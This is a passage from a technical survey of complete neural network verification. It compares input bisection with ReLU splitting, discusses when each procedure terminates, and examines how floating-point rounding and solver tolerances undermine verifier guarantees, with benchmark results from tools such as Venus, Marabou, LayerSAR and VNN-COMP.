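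A limit on the total number of bisections per path gives the same guarantee with a smaller worst case. If the limit is K, no path has more than N + K splits. With K = 20, the maximum is 40 splits instead of 100. But the verifier may use up its bisections near the top of the tree and have none left where they would help more.

### Bisecting first and then solving each box

A verifier can also do the two kinds of split in separate stages. It first bisects the input region to a fixed depth D, then runs a complete solver that splits only ReLUs on each of the 2ᴰ boxes. The procedure ends because there are finitely many boxes and the solver ends on each one. Bisecting first is worthwhile if it makes many ReLUs stable, since this leaves the solver fewer cases to check.

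The verifier Venus, introduced in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020), uses this design. Its solver works on a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each unstable ReLU gets one such variable to represent its phase. The solver runs branch and bound on these variables, so it splits ReLUs inside each box.

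Venus uses a score, rather than a fixed depth limit, to decide whether to bisect a box. The score is the share of units that are stable on the box, minus the share that were stable on the original region, divided by the m-th root of the depth. Venus bisects the box if the average score of the two halves would be higher than the box's score. It also stops bisecting when the share of stable units exceeds a cut-off.

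As printed, this rule can run forever. Consider the earlier example ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) on [0, 1], whose two units both change phase at x = 1/3:

1. Both units are unstable on [0, 1], so the score is 0.
2. Bisecting at 1/2 makes both units stable on the right half, which gets a positive score. On the left half both are still unstable, and its score is 0.
3. The average is positive, so Venus bisects.
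4. The left half is now in the same position as the original interval. Since no midpoint ever falls on 1/3, one box at every level has a score of 0 and gets bisected.

The cut-off doesn't help, because the share of stable units on that box is always zero, and neither does the depth penalty, because it shrinks the halves' positive average but never to zero. The splitting procedure returns its list of boxes only when it finishes, so the solver would never start, even though it could have settled the original query with two 0/1 variables. Setting a maximum depth would fix this.

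In the experiments, whether bisection was worthwhile depended on the network. On 172 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of one hour per query and 24 hours for the whole set, Venus solved 170. NSVerify, which uses a mixed-integer program without input splitting, solved 6. On 100 robustness queries for a digit classifier with 784 inputs, Venus solved all 100 and NSVerify solved 95, but bisection did not contribute to Venus's result. When Botoeva and colleagues added only bisection to the basic program, it still solved 98 queries, and the average time rose from 38 to 43 seconds.

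The improvement on the digit classifier came from two other techniques. One adds constraints that tighten the linear relaxation of the units. Alone, this raised the number solved from 98 to 100 and cut the average time slightly, to 36 seconds. The other uses dependencies, which are pairs of units where fixing the phase of one forces the phase of the other. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all phase combinations. Dependencies alone left the number solved at 98 but cut the average time to 26 seconds. More dependencies can be found in smaller boxes, because the units' intervals are tighter.

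### Splitting again when time runs out

A fixed depth is hard to choose in advance. If it is too small, some boxes are still too hard, and if it is too large, the verifier cuts up regions that were already easy. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, let the solver's running time decide. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, is part of Marabou, a verifier that implements Reluplex:

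1. Cut the problem into as many pieces as there are processors and give each piece a time limit.
2. Run the complete solver on each piece.
3. Stop if the solver finds a violation, and discard the piece if it proves that there is none.
4. If the solver reaches the time limit, cut the piece into four and multiply the limit for the new pieces by a factor F, which Wu and colleagues set to 1.5.

With an infinite initial limit, step 4 never happens and the algorithm reduces to the previous design.

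By their Theorem 1, the algorithm is sound and complete if the solver is sound and complete and the pieces cover the whole problem. The theorem doesn't cover termination, but Wu and colleagues add, without a proof, that the algorithm terminates under modest assumptions if F is greater than 1. Whether the limits have to grow depends on how the algorithm cuts the pieces.

If the verifier cuts the input region, increasing the solver's time limit each round is enough to ensure that the search ends. The solver has at most 2ᴺ phase patterns to check on any box, so some time T is long enough for every box. Once the limit exceeds T, no call times out. If the first limit is 30 seconds, the limit grows by half each round, and T is one day, this takes at most 20 rounds. In exact arithmetic, T rises slowly with depth because each bisection can add a binary digit to the endpoints of a box, but the limit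 still eventually exceeds it.

With a constant limit, the search may never end. Suppose the margin is zero and f reaches zero at a point where the kinks of many units meet, with every coordinate of that point equal to 1/3. Any small box around the point contains a scaled-down copy of the same pattern of kinks, so the solver has as many cases to consider as before. Repeated halving puts the point in only a few different relative positions within its box. If the solver can't finish any of these cases within the limit, it times out at every level.

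A constant time limit is enough if the margin is nonzero and the solver starts each call with a bounding pass and a test input, because these settle any box that is small enough. It is also enough if the algorithm splits pieces by fixing ReLU phases, because no undecided units remain in a piece after at most N splits, and the limit then only has to be long enough to solve one linear program. In floating point, the limit can also grow linearly instead of geometrically, for example by a minute per round, as long as it isn't capped below T.

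Theorem 2 of the same paper bounds the fraction of calls that time out. If t calls time out and each produces four new pieces, the tree has at least 4t + 1 nodes, so fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. Most of the running time may still be wasted, because a call that times out uses its entire time limit, while a successful call may take a fraction of a second.

Wu and colleagues compared input partitioning with ReLU partitioning on three sets of networks. TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from an image of 128 or 2,048 pixels, and the MNIST networks classify digits from 784 pixels. Each query had a one-hour limit. The two partitioned versions used eight cores, and the version without partitioning used one. The table gives the number of queries solved.

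| Benchmark | Queries | No partitioning | Input partitioning | ReLU partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On networks with five inputs, splitting the input region works slightly better than splitting ReLUs. On image networks, input splitting with eight cores solved fewer queries than the unpartitioned solver did with one. Halving the range of a single pixel makes hardly any ReLUs stable, so each half is about as hard to verify as the original region. Guaranteed termination doesn't help a user if each timeout replaces one problem with four that are equally hard.

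### Reusing what the solver learned on a larger box

Split-and-Conquer starts each new box with an empty list of phases. If the solver ruled out a combination of phases before it timed out, it may have to rule it out again on each new box. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid this repetition by keeping the ruled-out combinations, which they call conflicts.

A conflict is a set of phases for which no input in the box violates the property. It remains valid on every smaller box inside that box, because an input that broke it would also lie in the larger box. For example, a unit with pre-activation x can't be inactive while one with pre-activation x − 0.5 is active. Once the solver has recorded this conflict, it can discard any node that contains both phases in a smaller box. If a node contains only one of them, the solver can fix the other unit to the opposite phase without a split. A SAT solver, a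 program for Boolean formulas, tracks all the conflicts and finds these consequences.

A solver can reuse a conflict learned on a box in any part of that box, but not in the other half of a split. Suppose it splits [−1, 2] at 0.5. On [0.5, 2], a unit that computes ReLU(x) can't be inactive, so the solver may record its inactive phase as a conflict. On [−1, 0.5], the same unit is inactive for every negative x. Reusing the conflict there would exclude those inputs from the search and make the verifier unsound.

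Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method in Marabou on 680 queries generated while training a stability certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Of these, 491 needed input splitting. The time limit started at 5 seconds and grew by a factor of 1.5 with each bisection. Among these 491 queries, reusing conflicts reduced the average time per query from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and raised the number solved from 489 to 491. The solver recorded an average of only 7.9 conflicts per query and used them 1.7 times, so a few conflicts can save a lot of solving time.

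Reuse doesn't affect termination, since it only closes nodes or fixes phases. Elsaleh and colleagues also set an overall limit of 1,200 seconds "to prevent indefinite splitting". With a complete solver, the growing limits already rule out endless splitting in theory. The overall limit keeps the running time practical, but the verifier may stop without an answer.

### Cutting the input region along the kinks

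All the hybrids so far bisect boxes at midpoints, which rarely coincide with the kinks. A verifier can instead cut the input region along the kinks themselves, so that one cut both shrinks the region and fixes a phase. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show the advantage on a network that computes the larger of two inputs:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y in [0, 1].

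The property is that the output never exceeds 1, so f = 1 − max(x, y) and the margin is zero. On the square of side s in the corner at (1, 1), linear bound propagation gives a lower bound of −s/2. This is negative however small the square gets, so bisection never finishes. Mao and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic also cannot give exact bounds for this network with any finite set of boxes. A single cut along y = x proves the property, because f is 1 − y on one side and 1 − x on the other, and neither is negative.

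Cutting along a kink is easy in the first hidden layer, where each pre-activation is an affine function of the inputs. In later layers, the pre-activation depends on the phases of earlier units, so the kink may bend. LayerSAR, a verifier by Yin and colleagues, avoids bent kinks by always splitting a unit in the earliest layer that still has undetermined units. The phases of all units in earlier layers are then known, so the chosen unit's pre-activation is a single affine function of the inputs on the current piece, and its kink is flat.

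Each split fixes at least one more unit, so the depth can't exceed the number of units undetermined after the first pass. The input box shrinks only as a result of these splits, so no path contains a separate bisection and the second condition for completeness holds automatically.

The earlier function f = ReLU(ReLU(3x − 2y) + 1), with x and y in [0, 1], shows how the steps work together. The property to verify is f ≥ 0.

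1. As before, the first pass gives a lower limit of −1, the minimum of the line 3x − 2y + 1.
2. A violation is possible only where the line is negative, so LayerSAR adds the constraint 3x − 2y + 1 < 0. It asks a linear programming solver for a point that satisfies it, such as (0, 1), and runs the network there. The output is 1, so the point isn't a violation.
3. It splits the inner unit, whose kink is 3x − 2y = 0. The active case requires 3x − 2y > 0, which contradicts the constraint from step 2, so this piece is empty.
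4. In the inactive case, the constraint from step 2 gives 3x < 2y − 1 ≤ 1. Hence x is below 1/3 and y is above 1/2, and the box shrinks to [0, 1/3] × [1/2, 1].
5. The inner unit now outputs 0, so the outer unit's input is 1. Its output is also 1, which proves the property.

Step 4 matters because LayerSAR's bounding method uses only the box. It can't use the diagonal constraints directly, so LayerSAR solves two linear programs per input to turn them into a smaller box. In a test on ACAS Xu, shrinking the range of all five inputs after each split required 1.2 million passes of the bounding method. Shrinking only the first input's range required 1.5 billion, and without any shrinking LayerSAR failed on most of the properties. At the final leaves, where every unit is determined, LayerSAR uses a linear program to check the exact affine output against all the constraints themselves.

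### What goes wrong in later layers

Yin and colleagues use a small example to explain why the choice of layer matters. The network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two units in sequence:

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(4a − 1).

Suppose the verifier splits the second unit, b, first. While a is undetermined, the verifier can only bound 4a − 1 above by 2x + 1. Where 2x + 1 is negative, b must be inactive. Elsewhere, b may be in either phase, so the cut has not fixed its phase there. A later split on the first unit still leaves b undetermined for x ≥ 0, since its pre-activation is 4x − 1 there. A verifier that splits each unit at most once is then stuck. If it could split b again, it would cut at the true kink, x = 1/4, and finish.

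The same problem appeared in their experiment on ACAS Xu. They ran LayerSAR with four rules for choosing which unit to split, on 45 networks with four properties each and no time limit. The three rules that could pick units from any layer could split each unit only once.

| Rule for choosing the unit | Solved, of 180 | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| first undetermined layer | 180 | 188 |
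| random | 163 | 73,241 |
| gradient | 159 | 7,066 |
| dependencies | 160 | 4,978 |

On the unsolved queries, the verifier stopped because it had split every unit it was allowed to split, not because it ran out of time. This puts the other three rules at a disadvantage in the comparison, because repeated splits, or phase constraints inside a linear program for the whole network, would have let the search continue under those rules.

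LayerSAR was also the fastest on these 180 queries in a comparison with other tools, with a limit of one hour per query. The next fastest were nnenum, which splits ReLUs, at 400 seconds, and Venus2, the successor to Venus, at 527 seconds. LayerSAR's approach suits networks with few inputs, because shrinking the box for a network with 784 inputs takes 1,568 linear programs each time. On digit classifiers, LayerSAR proved fewer properties than nnenum and Venus2 when the perturbations were moderate, because its bounds were looser, but it found more violations when the perturbations were large.

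Hjort and Rezine allow cuts based on units in any layer. Their tool, DCut, computes a lower and an upper affine function for the pre-activation of the chosen unit and splits the region into as many as three pieces:

- Where the lower function is at least 0, the unit is active.
- Where the upper function is at most 0, the unit is inactive.
- In between, the unit is still undetermined.

For the unit b above, DCut's bounds are 2x − 1 and 2x + 1, so the unit is active for x ≥ 1/2 and inactive for x ≤ −1/2. The middle piece, from −1/2 to 1/2, contains the true kink at 1/4.

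DCut therefore lacks LayerSAR's guarantee. A path can pass through one middle piece after another without fixing any phase, so N doesn't limit its length. Hjort and Rezine acknowledge that termination is not guaranteed in general and prove only soundness. Choosing units from the first undetermined layer would restore that limit. In that layer, the two affine functions are identical, so the middle piece shrinks to the kink, which the other two pieces already include.

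DCut would also need an exact check at the leaves. It rotates the coordinates so that the latest cut becomes one side of a box, then bounds the network over that box and over a box in the original coordinates. Neither box represents all the earlier cuts. For example, the function y − 2x is never negative in the part of the unit square where y ≥ 2x and y ≥ 1 − 2x, but the tightest box in the original coordinates gives a lower bound of −0.5, and the tightest box aligned with the second cut gives −0.6. DCut could therefore fix the phase of every ReLU and still be unable to decide whether the property holds. A linear program over the collected cuts would decide such a leaf, and it would be small because its only variables are the network's inputs.

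Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.5% of the instances. It proved the property with 17,532 leaves in one instance where ReluVal needed 621,592, and with 64 in another where ReluVal needed 33,000. Its average leaf was shallower in only 45.8% of the instances, although the paper's conclusion says without qualification that the average depth was lower. Because every cut requires solving linear programs, DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the instances.

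## What rounding and solver tolerances do to the guarantee

Albarghouthi defines a neural network as a graph of operations over real numbers, and every termination and completeness result so far relies on that definition. Software, however, rounds the results of these operations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding occurs in both the verifier's calculations and the deployed network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier removes only the first source of error.

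### The kink at 1/3 in double precision

In exact arithmetic, f = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) is zero only at x = 1/3. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits and can't represent 1/3. The nearest double, p, is slightly smaller, and 3p is exactly 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴. The value of f at p depends on how the program computes 3x − 1:

- **Multiply, round, then subtract.** Doubles just below 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so 3p lies halfway between two of them. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 1. Both units then receive 1 − 1 = 0, and f = 0.
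- **Fused multiply-add.** This processor instruction multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. The second unit receives 2⁻⁵⁴, so f = 2⁻⁵⁴, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The next double above p, called q here, has 3q = 1 + 2⁻⁵³, which also rounds to 1. With separate rounding, f is therefore zero at exactly two doubles. With the fused instruction it is positive at every double, because 3x never equals 1. The property f > 0 has these verdicts:

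| Input region | Real numbers | Doubles, separate rounding | Doubles, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | fails at 1/3 | fails at p and q | holds |
| [q, 1] | holds | fails at q | holds |

Because the program rounds its results, a property proved over the real numbers may not hold for the program, and a violation found over the real numbers may not occur in it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also notes that ONNX, the usual file format for networks, doesn't necessarily fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different results on different platforms.

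### Solver tolerances at the leaves

Rounding doesn't make the tree of ReLU splits any deeper, so the search still ends. But its completeness relied on an exact linear program at each leaf, and ordinary solvers accept points that violate a constraint slightly, often by up to about 10⁻⁶. This can keep an empty leaf open. Consider

f(x) = 0.5 + 10⁶·ReLU(x) − 10⁶·ReLU(x − 10⁻⁷) on [−1, 1],

whose smallest value is 0.5. The leaf with the first unit inactive and the second active requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷, so it is empty. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may still accept x = 10⁻⁶. The affine function on this leaf is 0.6 − 10⁶x, which is −0.4 there.

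A verifier that accepts the solver's result without checking it reports a violation. One that runs the network at x = 10⁻⁶ gets 0.6 and rejects the counterexample, but it has no ReLU unit left to split, so it ends without an answer. Weights of a million are unusual, but six layers that each multiply a signal by ten have the same effect.

Dropping a leaf that contains inputs is worse, because it can produce a false proof. On the box [p, 1], a verifier that uses ordinary rounding computes 0 as the lower bound of 3x − 1, so it treats the first unit as always active and skips the inactive case. The exact lower bound is −2⁻⁵⁴, and the unit is inactive for inputs between p and 1/3. The error is tiny here, but later layers can magnify it. A solver can also wrongly report that a leaf is infeasible. Detecting a false proof takes more computation than detecting a false counterexample, which only requires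 rerunning the network on that input.

### Bisection runs out of numbers

Bisection can't continue forever in floating point. When bisection of [0, 1] follows the boxes containing 1/3, the 53rd midpoint is q. With separate rounding, the program returns f = 0 at q, so the verifier reports a violation. With the fused instruction, f is positive at every midpoint, and after 54 halvings the undecided box is [p, q], which contains no other double. A verifier that tests both p and q can then correctly report that f > 0 for every double in [0, 1], although the property fails at the real number 1/3.

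When the computed midpoint of p and q is one of the two endpoints, one "half" is the whole box again. The program has to detect this, or it will split the same box forever.

With that check, bisection always ends in principle, since the input region contains finitely many doubles. The limit is far out of reach for most networks:

- [0, 1] contains about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ doubles. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 146 years.
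- Five inputs in [0, 1] have about 2 × 10⁹³ combinations.
- For an image with 784 pixels, letting each brightness level change by at most one step allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Bisection doesn't have to test every point, but a zero margin can still make it impractical. In the earlier example with four inputs and a diagonal kink, cutting the region into cubes of side 2⁻⁵³ leaves about 10⁴⁹ cubes that touch the kink. Even if the search finished, its result would hold only for doubles, not for the real numbers between them, and only for the arithmetic that the verifier used.

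### Wrong answers from complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the complete verifier MIPVerify in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Like Venus, MIPVerify uses mixed-integer linear programs, which it solves with Gurobi. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched near the worst input for an image that the real software misclassified.

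Jia and Rinard tested 64 cases on each of five implementations of the network's convolution layers and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases for the Winograd implementation, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of the 64 for matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. They deliberately moved every image close to the boundary, so these are not error rates for ordinary queries.

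Looser bounds gave some protection against false results. CROWN, used without splitting, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced none of MIPVerify's false robustness results. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false result with a network they designed for the purpose.

Solvers can also miss a violation. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks on which roundoff causes MIPVerify to report a feasible problem as infeasible. This happened with all three solvers they tried (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

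Murray examined an incomplete certifier whose implementation is formally verified and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. It certifies an image if the leading class is ahead by more than a bound on how far the lead can fall within the permitted distance. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but at distances of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard distances, a search found none for test images on ordinarily trained networks.

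But when Murray altered the networks to magnify rounding errors while leaving their accuracy almost unchanged, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for the digit classifier and 370 (7.9%) for a photograph classifier. Rounding therefore matters most when a proof has almost no margin or when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier.

### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

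The annual competition has to decide whether a reported violation is real, but the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the results twice, once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Two of the seven tools, NNV and nnenum, swapped places between the two rankings.

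A tolerance on the constraints changes the query. One tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample that satisfied only the relaxed constraints, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the procedure for 2026:

1. The submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0) on a CPU and ignore any output that the tool submitted.
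3. If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct.
4. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". The tool avoids the penalty, but the organisers can't use this result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

The competition report is inconsistent about scoring the last case. It states that only exact counterexamples earn the regular score, but later states that near misses earn full points.

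Under these rules, p is a correct counterexample to f > 0 if the runtime rounds before subtracting, and correct with tolerance if the runtime uses the fused instruction. The tolerance works like δ in a δ-complete verifier. On a query with a margin of 0.00005, one tool can prove the property while another reports a near miss, and neither loses points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the same software for every check makes such borderline verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation.

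False proofs are harder to catch because a tool that wrongly reports "property holds" loses points only if another tool finds an exact counterexample. For benchmarks with known answers, the organisers plan to explore using those answers as the ground truth. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in 2026, with counts ranging from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. These counts don't measure rounding errors alone, because they also include missing counterexamples and ordinary bugs. For example, Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

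### Outward rounding and exact fractions

A verifier can keep its own bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. At x = p, this outward rounding puts 3x between 1 − 2⁻⁵³ and 1, and f between 0 and 2⁻⁵³. The interval for f contains the results of both programs, but it also includes 0, so the verifier can't decide whether f > 0.

Outward rounding also changes the termination theorem for bisection. The bounding error on a box of width w is at most Kw + r, where r is an allowance for rounding that doesn't vanish as the box shrinks. The margin therefore has to exceed r, not just zero, to guarantee a proof.

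Every step that affects a bound needs this treatment. Zombori and colleagues note that ReluVal computes the coefficients of its symbolic intervals in ordinary floating point, so its published version isn't completely reliable. PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, is advertised as floating-point sound only for its CPU calculations.

Rounding in the deployed network needs a separate allowance. If the program's output differs from the exact value f by at most E everywhere in the input region, a proof that f > E over the real numbers guarantees that the program's output is positive. For |3x − 1| + 0.01 in double precision, E is below 10⁻¹⁵, so the margin of 0.01 is more than enough. With a margin of zero, f > E cannot be proved. E also depends on the implementation, and Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or to less precise hardware can invalidate the proof. They also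 reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the difference is not guaranteed to cover the rounding error.

Such allowances can use up most of the margin. Murray compared two methods that account for floating-point rounding on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, certified almost nothing on four of them because its rounding allowance was so large. Murray's method, which bounds E over the whole region around each image, lost few certificates except on the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, and measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered most of those. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

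Exact rational arithmetic stores 1/3 as a fraction, finds f = 0 there, and restores the completeness of ReLU splitting over the real numbers, but it is slow because the numerators and denominators grow during the calculation. Murray found it too slow at scale even for bounding the norms of the weight matrices; double precision with tracked errors was orders of magnitude faster. Jia and Rinard add that the solver's input must also be computed exactly, and that the result applies only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that supported exact arithmetic. They instead propose quantising the network, which restricts weights and activations to coarse grids so that the program can round away any numerical error.

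### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also keep its fast arithmetic and produce a proof for another program to check. If the property is false, the proof is an input that violates it. If the property is true, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) builds a proof tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a certificate at each leaf showing that it contains no violation.

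The certificates come from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints that contradict one another. It guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints is plainly impossible. Take f = |3x − 1| + 0.1 and the property f > 0, with one ReLU split:

1. In the active case, the phase requires 1 − 3x ≤ 0. The second unit is then inactive, so a violation requires 3x − 0.9 ≤ 0.
2. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of weights (1, 1).
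3. The inactive case requires 3x − 1 ≤ 0 and, for a violation, 1.1 − 3x ≤ 0. The same weights again give 0.1 ≤ 0.

The proof must also justify the claim in step 1 that the second unit is inactive. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such deductions bound-tightening lemmas.

The weights don't have to be exact. If rounding changes the weight on 1 − 3x in step 1 to 0.999999, the sum becomes 0.000003x + 0.099999 ≤ 0, which is still impossible for x in [0, 1]. The checker only has to evaluate this sum reliably. If f = |3x − 1| and the property is f ≥ 0, the margin is zero and the same rounding error invalidates the certificate.

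The checker traverses the tree and computes sums and products, without division. If rounding led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. A failed check can also mean the property is true but the certificate is flawed. The user can then pass that leaf to a slower solver with sound arithmetic and insert its proof into the tree.

With this approach, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. The checker is small enough to verify formally, whereas *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature neural network verifier as nearly infeasible.

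The main drawback is the size of the proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits. A tree with 100,000 leaves, each with 1,000 double-precision weights, takes 800 megabytes before any lemmas. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "property holds" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such a proof would still describe the network over the real numbers, so it would have to establish f > E rather than f > 0 to cover the deployed program.

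## Running times, and how to recognise a search that will not end

A finite tree can still be far too large to search. In experiments by Bunel and colleagues, a single linear program for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs took more than two seconds, so a one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800. At one program per node, that is enough to finish a complete tree on nine unstable units, but not on ten. Ladner and colleagues cap the combined time limits of all queries in a competition benchmark at six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 queries. A user therefore needs to know which method is likely to finish in time, and whether an unfinished run is worth continuing.

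### Input and ReLU splits under a time limit

Bunel and colleagues ran each query on one processor core.

| Networks | Queries | Inputs | Hidden units | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision detection | 500 | 6 | 59 | 2 hours | most methods solve all queries in about 10 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 | 300 | 2 hours | input bisection solves 98.4% within an hour |
| Small digit classifier | 1,200 | 784 | 1,226 | 1 hour | ReLU splitting is best, except on the hardest queries |
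| Larger digit classifier | 1,000 | 784 | 4,804 | 1 hour | ReLU splitting is best |

The winning method on ACAS Xu tries bisecting each input, computes a quick bound for each half, and keeps the split whose worse half has the highest bound. Reluplex, which splits ReLUs, solved only 79.26% of the queries in two hours.

Most of that gap has little to do with the kind of split. Bunel and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that recomputed every unit's interval with linear programs after each split. One bisected the longest side of the box and the other fixed the first undecided ReLU, and their results were close. Choosing the cut more carefully reduced the number of pieces by a factor of ten. Recomputing the intervals also helped a lot. The simple ReLU method clearly beat Planet, an older solver that uses the same splits and relaxation but doesn't recompute the intervals.

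Recomputing every interval was too slow on the digit classifiers. Bunel and colleagues first tried the methods on easy queries, which a mixed-integer solver could finish within 100 seconds. With the same limit, the simple ReLU method solved none of them, while the best input method solved some. BaBSR, which performed best overall, also splits ReLUs, but it scores all the undecided units in one backward pass and accepts looser intervals. The time each step took therefore mattered as much as the kind of split. Input bisection also has slow steps here, because trying a cut along each of the 784 inputs takes 1,568 bound calculations.

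On the hardest queries for the smaller classifier, the mixed-integer solver slightly outperformed BaBSR. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable deep in the tree.

### Networks with a known margin

Bunel and colleagues built a set of networks called TwinStream to study strongly correlated units. Each network contains two identical copies of a random network, which receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a constant m, so the output is m for every input, and m is the margin. The earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + m is a TwinStream network with one unit per copy.

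The set has 81 networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs and three different margins, which the paper lists as 1e2, 1 and 10. The first is probably a misprint for 1e−2, which would put the margins in increasing order. A mixed-integer solver did best and the two input-bisection methods did worst, even though all the networks are small. Reluplex reported violations for several networks, which must be false because the output is always positive. BaBSR also did badly. Its score is calculated as if fixing one unit left the others unchanged, but here each unit is paired with another that always changes phase with it.

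Bunel and colleagues report the TwinStream results for all margins together, so they don't show how each method's running time depends on m. Part of this dependence follows from how the networks are constructed. Since m is only added at the end, the lower bound on any piece is m − e, where the error e doesn't depend on m. A verifier that always bisects the longest side therefore builds the same tree for every margin, but goes deeper when m is smaller. Reducing m from 10 to 0.01 requires errors 1,000 times smaller, which takes about ten more halvings of every side near a kink, or about 50 more levels with five inputs.

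For ReLU splitting with exact leaves, the margin doesn't affect the worst case. If each copy has n ReLUs, the tree has at most 4ⁿ leaves. Twin ReLUs always share a phase, so an emptiness test can discard all but 2ⁿ of these leaves.

Bunel and colleagues varied the margin separately on another set, PCAMNIST, whose networks decide whether a digit is odd or even. They kept the network fixed, with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 units, and changed the margin from −10,000 to 10,000. For almost all methods, queries were easy when the margin was large, whether positive or negative, and much harder when it was near zero. The set has only 27 networks, too few to show exactly how fast the running time grows as the margin approaches zero.

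### Benchmarks with few inputs

The number of inputs that vary can be small even when the network is huge. In the report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues list this number for each benchmark as its effective input dimension:

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 |
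| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |

A cGAN network generates an image from one distance and four noise values, then estimates the distance from the image. It may have far more ReLUs than a small photograph classifier, but bisection has only five input dimensions to split. This number also depends on the query. The VGGNet16 benchmark uses the same network for queries that change one pixel of an image and queries that change all of them.

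The competition results don't show which kind of split solved a query, because the organisers score each tool as a whole and teams choose its settings. Teams' choices do reflect what they expect to work. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, bisects inputs on smaller networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, which came fourth, splits both at once. α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of split, and its team reports that a new technique for discarding parts of a piece more than halved the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

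The Marabou experiments described earlier are a more direct comparison, because the same solver ran with both kinds of partition. Input partitioning did slightly better on ACAS Xu and much worse on image networks.

### What to record during a bisection run

Suppose a bisection run is still going after a day. Call it a round each time the verifier has halved every side of the open boxes once. After each round, record:

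- the lowest lower bound on any open box
- the smallest value of f found by an attack or a test input
- the side lengths of the smallest box and of the box with the lowest bound
- the number of unstable ReLUs in each open box, and which units they are
- the number of open boxes and their positions

As long as the lowest bound is negative, the margin lies between the first two values. With d inputs, a round takes d levels of the tree, so the bound may hardly change from one level to the next even in a run that will end. In a depth-first search, the lowest bound often belongs to a box that has not yet been processed, and the bound may not change for hours. The record is easier to interpret if the search switches for a while to processing the box with the lowest bound first.

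The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + m on [−1, 2] shows why the trend matters more than any single value:

| Round | Lowest bound, m = 0.01 | Lowest bound, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1567 | −0.1667 |
| 3 | −0.0733 | −0.0833 |
| 4 | −0.0317 | −0.0417 |
| 5 | −0.0108 | −0.0208 |
| 6 | −0.0004 | −0.0104 |

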